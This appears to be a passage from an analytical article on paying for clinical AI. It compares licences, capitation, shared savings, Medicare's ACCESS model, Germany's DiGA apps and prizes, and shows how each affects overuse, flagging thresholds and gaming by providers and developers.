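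Developers can take on some of the risk. Parikh and Helmchen mention a maker of implanted heart devices that offered rebates of up to 45% if patients needed a second operation, and makers of infection-resistant catheters that charged less in return for a share of the savings. A developer of diagnostic AI could likewise refund part of its licence fee if false alarms exceeded an agreed number, which would give it a reason to keep its threshold for flagging high.

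A flat licence works best for large hospitals. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that economic evaluations of radiology AI look most favourable at high volumes and fixed prices. A $10,000 annual licence costs $1 a scan at a hospital that takes 10,000 scans a year, and $20 a scan at one that takes 500.

### Slow adoption under fixed budgets

In May 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on paying for clinical AI with leaders from health systems, insurers, developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. PHTI's July report, *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), concludes that fee-for-service will inflate costs, while capitation and performance pay (fees adjusted for quality or spending, including bundled payments) give providers too little reason to adopt AI.

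Caroline Pearson, PHTI's head, has argued that when fees are based on clinicians' time, even software that only assists a doctor can raise spending. If the software halves the length of a visit and the fee stays the same, the doctor can see up to twice as many patients and bill up to twice as much. Many experts expect AI to raise health spending in the near term for similar reasons, according to Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* (2026).

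PHTI gives several reasons why AI adoption is slow under fixed budgets. Hospitals have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they save anything. Most also deal with several insurers that pay in different ways, and a clinic with a fifth of its patients on capitation is unlikely to build a separate blood-pressure service for them. Hospitals also struggle to justify buying any one tool because it is hard to tell which one made patients better.

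The main evidence is a survey of 276 organisations whose contracts made them answerable for the cost of their patients' care. Only a third had adopted digital tools for treating opioid addiction, and they used them alongside ordinary care. Fixed budgets therefore don't guarantee adoption, but the survey doesn't show that organisations on fee-for-service would have adopted more. Low uptake is a problem only if the tools were worth having.

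PHTI favours rates that start high enough to attract developers and then fall as use grows and evidence accumulates. It also favours holding back part of the payment until results arrive. Developers and investors at the workshop would benefit from a high starting rate, and PHTI does not settle how to set it.

### Which radiology tools need a payment of their own

Payers don't have to treat all AI alike. In *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, Lobig, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) sort radiology AI programs by their benefit and the evidence for it. Most of the group work for Bayer, which sells medical imaging products.

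Some AI programs only save a hospital time or effort, which may be enough incentive to buy them. Others make a scan more accurate or extract new information from it. Lobig and colleagues argue that payers must pay separately for these if evidence shows that they improve outcomes for society. According to HTN's *To pay or not to pay for AI applications in radiology?*, they also think payers should consider paying without that evidence if the expected benefit is large and reasonably certain.

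The exception is risky. Computer-aided mammography might have qualified for it in 2001, before researchers had studied it in ordinary practice.

Lobig and colleagues also show how much the evidence behind Medicare's payments varied. Medicare had considered only eight of the more than 200 radiology programs with FDA clearance. It turned down two that applied for inpatient add-on payments, which require a substantial clinical improvement. One was Rapid ASPECTS, which scores brain scans after a stroke. Its scores matched experts' more closely than radiologists' scores did, and a study in Egypt found that patients got treatment about 15 minutes sooner, but Medicare wanted evidence that patients recovered better. Outpatient payments had no such requirement, and Medicare granted one to MRCP+, which measures blocked bile ducts, based mainly on tests with 3D-printed models.

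### Fees that expire or shrink

A temporary payment gives developers some income while payers find out whether a tool works. Parikh and Helmchen base this idea on Medicare's extra payment for new kidney failure drugs, which lasts two or three years. Medicare uses data from that period to adjust its bundled payment, which then covers the drug. Payment for AI could work the same way.

While the extra payment lasts, it rewards volume much as an ordinary fee does. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the inpatient add-on may also encourage developers to set high prices because they have to show that their technology is costly. A developer could also release a slightly different product every few years to restart the extra payment. Navathe points to a stricter alternative,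 in which Medicare covers an unproven service only for patients in an approved trial or registry. Medicare has seldom used it because it is complicated to run and decisions take a long time.

Another option is a per-use fee that falls as use rises. Suppose a payer gives each hospital $50 for each of its first 1,000 analyses in a year, $20 for each of the next 4,000 and $2 for each one after that. A hospital that runs 10,000 analyses collects $140,000 instead of the $500,000 it would get at $50 each. An extra analysis brings in only $2, close to the cost of computing it, so the hospital has little reason to include patients who won't benefit. A small clinic that runs fewer than 1,000 analyses a year still earns $50 for each one.

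This schedule has almost no effect on the threshold, because flags don't change the fee. Hospitals could exploit it by splitting their volume among several sites, or by buying several programs that each start again at $50. Developers would have to charge on a similar schedule, or a hospital that pays $30 per analysis would lose $28 on each one beyond the first 5,000.

The discount has to depend on each hospital's own volume. If the price falls only as national use grows, a hospital that runs extra analyses barely affects the price and still earns the full current fee for each one. Medicare had this problem with a formula introduced in 1997, which cut every doctor's fees when total spending exceeded a target. No doctor could avoid the cut by providing fewer services. Congress blocked the cuts year after year and abolished the formula in 2015.

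### Shared savings

Medicare also lets groups of doctors and hospitals, called accountable care organisations, take responsibility for the cost of caring for a set of patients. Members still earn ordinary fees, but if total spending stays below a benchmark, the group keeps part of the difference. These groups saved Medicare $2.5 billion in 2025, their best result so far, according to *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026). The accuracy of such figures depends on how well the benchmark predicts what Medicare would have spent otherwise.

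If a group keeps half of any savings and earns $50 for an analysis that costs it $1, the analysis adds $50 to Medicare's spending and reduces the group's share of savings by $25. The group's gain falls from $49 to $24, so it still profits from running more analyses, but about half as much.

The effect on follow-up is larger when another provider does the follow-up. If a flag leads to a $300 scan at an unconnected hospital, the group loses $150 in savings and earns nothing, so it has a reason to want a stricter threshold. If the group does the scan itself at a cost of $100, it makes $200 on the scan, loses $150 in savings, and comes out $50 ahead.

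Shared savings also reward tools that prevent expensive illness, with no fee for the tool itself. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* cites software that finds patients who have missed preventive care and software that reduces emergency visits. But the savings arrive late, and Barr (2026) argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* that many practices lack the data systems to succeed under this kind of payment. Groups can also game the benchmark by attracting patients who are healthier than their records suggest.

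### Prizes and promised purchases

In an advance market commitment, a payer promises money for a tool that doesn't exist yet. Parikh and Helmchen describe a prize for the first developer to meet set requirements, who must publish the code so that others can improve it. Organisers of a contest during the Covid pandemic used this approach to get forecasts of infection rates. A prize doesn't depend on use, so it doesn't encourage overuse, but it also doesn't pay anyone to install or maintain the winning program. Venkatesh and colleagues think prizes are most useful for showing that an idea works, because building a program fit for clinics costs far more.

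A promised purchase does more for adoption. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses and agreed to sell later ones cheaply. A payer could similarly promise $50 for each of the first 100,000 AI eye exams in rural clinics if the developer agreed to charge no more than $5 for each exam after that.

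If a prize goes to the program with the highest sensitivity, developers will lower their thresholds for flagging scans to win it, so the score has to include false alarms as well. Developers can also tune a program to the test scans. Parikh and Helmchen's proposal to pay more for tools that work in several settings would help with this, because a program that fits one hospital's scanners or patients too closely should do worse elsewhere.

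### How Medicare's ACCESS model pays for results

Medicare's ACCESS model pays organisations to manage patients' chronic illnesses, and full payment depends on measured results. The voluntary programme began on July 5, 2026 and will run for ten years. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) counts 160 accepted organisations, and other counts range from more than 150 to nearly 200. They include virtual clinics, app developers and makers of wearable devices. *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* (O'Reilly) lists Headspace, Noom, Weight Watchers and Withings among them. According to PALTmed (2026), most of the organisations accepted by April had not served Medicare patients before.

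Participants don't have to use AI, but PHTI expects the low rates to push them towards automation. Manatt's *From Pledge to Practice* describes the rates as far below the market price of such services. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists the maximum for each patient:

| Conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic disease, such as high blood pressure | $360 | $180 |
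| More advanced disease, such as diabetes | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None yet |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 |

For a patient with high blood pressure, Medicare's share of the $360 is $288, and the patient owes the other $72 unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month until it reaches $144, and holds back the other $144 until the 12-month care period ends. The organisation can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all of their targets. For blood pressure, the target is an upper reading below 130 or a fall of 15 points. Patients who drop out generally count as failures. CMS can also reduce the payment if too many patients get similar Medicare-funded care elsewhere.

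These rules remove most of the reward for extra services. According to CMS, a participant can't bill Medicare for anything else it does for an enrolled patient. A financially separate company has to bill for any scans or laboratory tests that the participant orders. A participant whose software sends too many blood-pressure alerts creates more work for its staff and earns nothing extra. It can still increase its income by enrolling more people. Referring doctors also have a small incentive. They can bill about $30 for each review of a patient's progress, up to roughly $100 a year, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*.

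### Ways to game ACCESS

Participants will do best with patients who are easy to help. Someone whose blood pressure starts at 132 can bring in the first-year rate and needs to improve by only 3 points. A patient with high blood pressure, obesity and high cholesterol has to meet three targets. If the patient has an independent 70% chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting all three is 34%. CMS set targets for improvement partly to make participants less likely to avoid very sick patients, and it plans to publish each organisation's results adjusted for how ill its patients were. But once half of its patients have succeeded, a participant earns nothing more for helping the rest.

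Participants can submit final readings up to 90 days before the year ends for heart and metabolic conditions, and up to 180 days before for pain and depression. A success still counts if the patient gets worse afterwards. An organisation that monitors a patient continuously could therefore wait until the readings are good and submit those.

Some patients will improve even if the service does nothing, because people tend to sign up when their readings are unusually high, and later readings usually fall back towards their average. Others will improve because their own doctor changed their medication. The ACCESS payment formula has no comparison group, so Medicare will pay for some of these improvements as though the participant had caused them.

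Accountable care organisations have a reason to send patients to ACCESS until 2028. CMS won't count ACCESS payments in these groups' spending before then, so a group could keep its share of any savings without bearing the cost of the service.

### Early results from ACCESS

No one knows yet whether ACCESS improves patients' health, because the first care periods won't end until July 2027, but CMS has already decided to expand it. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, addiction and quitting smoking will open in the spring. Insurers that cover 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payments, and in November CMS was writing to Medicare patients about the programme, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

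The psychiatrist Robert Trestman told Rebernik (2026) that the project "skips over the validation stage" and turns patients into unwitting testers. Withholding half the money limits what Medicare loses on a useless service, but it doesn't protect a patient who relied on that service instead of seeing a doctor.

HFMA's *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026) reports that Katie Gilfillan of HFMA worries ACCESS will fragment care by moving it from patients' own doctors to technology companies. PHTI agrees that the design doesn't suit ordinary clinics, because they would lose their other Medicare fees for enrolled patients.

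### Why screening and triage are hard to pay by results

PHTI argues that payment by outcome needs a specific result that a payer can measure reliably and attribute to the tool. Blood pressure is easy to measure and responds to treatment within months. Screening for a rare disease has no comparable result to measure. If 50 of every 10,000 people screened would otherwise die of the disease within five years, a program that prevented five of those deaths would have a large benefit. But the number of deaths at a hospital that screened 10,000 people would often vary by seven or more through chance alone, and nobody would know the result for five years.

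Triage software, which moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, speeds up alerts, but patients' outcomes also depend on everyone who acts on those alerts. Lobig and colleagues describe the evidence for Viz LVO, which notified doctors of a blocked artery after about 7 minutes, compared with 59 minutes in ordinary practice. Patients treated after one health system introduced it were also much less disabled five days after treatment than earlier patients had been. The software clearly made the alerts faster, but how much it contributed to the better recovery is unclear, because ambulances, surgeons and the mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods.

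Paying for better outcomes can also reward a lower threshold for flagging, because overdiagnosis can make outcomes look better. When Aidoc applied to Medicare for an add-on payment for software that finds blood clots in the lungs, it submitted a study in which deaths within 120 days of diagnosis fell from 15.5% to 9.6% after hospitals introduced the software. Medicare turned the application down because the studies didn't compare the software with existing ways of prioritising scans. Finding more harmless clots would also lower this death rate. If doctors diagnose 100 patients and 15 die, and software then finds 50 more people with tiny, harmless clots, the rate falls from 15% to 10% without anyone living longer.

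Payers could avoid that problem by measuring deaths among everyone scanned instead of everyone diagnosed. They could also base payment on something closer to the software's work, such as the time from scan to alert. But a lower threshold improves that measure too, because the program then alerts doctors to cases it would otherwise have missed. To discourage this, a payer would have to deduct money for false alarms, as in the contract for confirmed cases described earlier.

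Outcome targets can also harm patients directly. Venkatesh and colleagues note that CMS once used patients' ratings of their pain control to help set hospital payments, but stopped because of concern that this encouraged doctors to prescribe too many opioids.

### Germany's prescribed apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA, which public insurers pay for. Most treat a condition, such as depression, insomnia or back pain. The insurer pays a fee for each prescription, which usually lasts 90 days, whether or not the patient keeps using the app. A developer without enough evidence can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, while it runs a study. The developer sets its own price in the first year and then has to negotiate one with the insurers' association.

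By the association's figures, the apps had cost public insurers about €234 million by the end of 2024, which is tiny beside the more than €300 billion they spend each year. Volume has therefore not been the main problem, and the association complains about prices and evidence. Developers charged more than €500 on average in the first year and a little over €200 after negotiation, and only about a fifth of the apps had shown a benefit when first listed. The association pays the bills, so it has an interest in lower prices, but a fall of more than half suggests the first-year prices were well above what insurers thought the apps were worth.

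The price cuts were hard on some developers. Aidhere, which made an app for people with obesity, filed for insolvency in 2023 after an arbitration board cut its price by more than half. From 2026, a 2024 law makes at least 20% of each app's price depend on measured performance. This moves Germany towards the American experiment with ACCESS, though with much less money at stake for each patient.

Software that reads scans for doctors falls outside this scheme. *Valuing diagnostic AI* (2025) reports that neither of Germany's two main fee schedules for doctors covers AI-generated results. It proposes scoring each program on four criteria, including the complexity of the disease and how much of the work the AI does, and basing its fee on the score. For reading a chest X-ray, it suggests a value of €10 to €18 under public insurance. One institution behind the proposal is a company that develops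 diagnostic software.

*Valuing diagnostic AI* presents a fee matched to a program's contribution as a safeguard against overuse. Such a fee should keep payers from overspending on simple tools, but a hospital would still earn the full amount for every extra X-ray it ran through the software.

Britain ties payment more closely to evidence. Under the MedTech Funding Mandate, local health bodies have to pay for a technology if NICE, the national assessment body, recommends it, it saves money within three years, and it costs the system less than £20 million in each of those years. Heartflow's artery analysis has qualified. The rule gives payers firm evidence and a cap on spending, but it excludes tools that are worth their cost but don't save money.

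### The methods side by side

| Way to pay | Volume of use | Threshold | Adoption of useful tools | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | No extra income for the developer | Depends on the hospital's follow-up income | Good in large hospitals, poor in small ones | Neglecting the product between renewals |
| No separate payment, within a bundle | Little reason for overuse | Stricter if follow-up comes out of the bundle | Only tools that save the hospital money | Moving tests outside the bundle |
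| Capitation | Discourages use | Tends to be too strict | Slow | Enrolling healthy people or recording extra diagnoses |
| Temporary add-on | Rewards use while it lasts | Like an ordinary fee | Fast at first | High prices and "new" versions |
| Falling per-use price | Rewards early uses only | Little effect | Good in small clinics | Splitting volume among sites or products |
| Shared savings | Weakens the reward for volume | Stricter if others do the follow-up | Modest, because savings come late | Choosing patients who cost less than the benchmark |
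| Outcome-linked payment | Rewards enrolling patients | Right only if false alarms count | Good where results are quick and measurable | Choosing easy patients and good days to measure |
| Prize or promised purchase | None for a prize, capped for a purchase | Set by the conditions | Creates tools, and spreads them only if it funds purchases | Tuning the program to the test |

Capitation and shared savings are the payment methods most likely to lead to underuse. Only a few methods give developers a reason to choose the right threshold, and those work only if the payer can count false alarms.

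### The case for keeping fees per use

Per-use fees have advantages where patients get too little care. Parikh and Helmchen note that CMS expects AI to improve access to services such as diabetic eye screening in rural and underserved areas. A small clinic can earn a fee from its first patient, whereas a flat licence is a financial risk because the clinic can't be sure how many patients will come. With 100 diabetic patients a year, a clinic would pay $100 an exam for a $10,000 licence, but $25 if it paid the developer per use.

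The formula behind the proposed fee of about $50 for an AI eye exam is meant to increase access. It sets the fee at what Medicare already spends on eye exams per eligible patient, counting those who never get one. At that fee, Medicare could pay for an AI exam for every eligible patient without spending more in total, although patients with a positive result would still need to see a specialist. Venkatesh and colleagues object that the formula gives a lower fee to services that few patients receive, even when the reasons for low use are outside the developer's control.

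Small developers also benefit from fees per use. A billing code gives every clinic in the country the same route to payment, while bundles and licences require a developer to persuade each hospital separately. Payment by results delays income, so an ACCESS participant with 1,000 patients with high blood pressure may wait at least a year for up to $144,000. A company like Weight Watchers can afford that more easily than a start-up can. An investor at PHTI's workshop liked the ten-year length of ACCESS because "capital flees uncertainty", and a published fee gives investors some of the same certainty.

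Doctors may also refuse to use AI that reduces their income. Sharif Vakili of Stanford University told HFMA that a doctor who bills by time loses money if software cuts a visit from 30 minutes to 15. Vakili and colleagues propose letting doctors bill for managing the software, with a fee based on the complexity of the patient's care. This would remove the penalty for adopting a useful tool, but if the fee fully made up for the shorter visit, the payer would save nothing.

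A fee per use is safest when the payer can limit both the number of uses and the income from follow-up. An annual AI eye exam for diabetic patients comes close to meeting both conditions. Medicare knows who has diabetes and could pay for only one exam per patient each year, so use couldn't rise above the recommended level. A primary care practice that gets a positive result usually refers the patient to an unaffiliated eye specialist, and so earns nothing from a false alarm. Software that analyses hospital scans has neither safeguard if the hospital decides how many scans to take and how many programs to run on each, and performs the biopsies itself.
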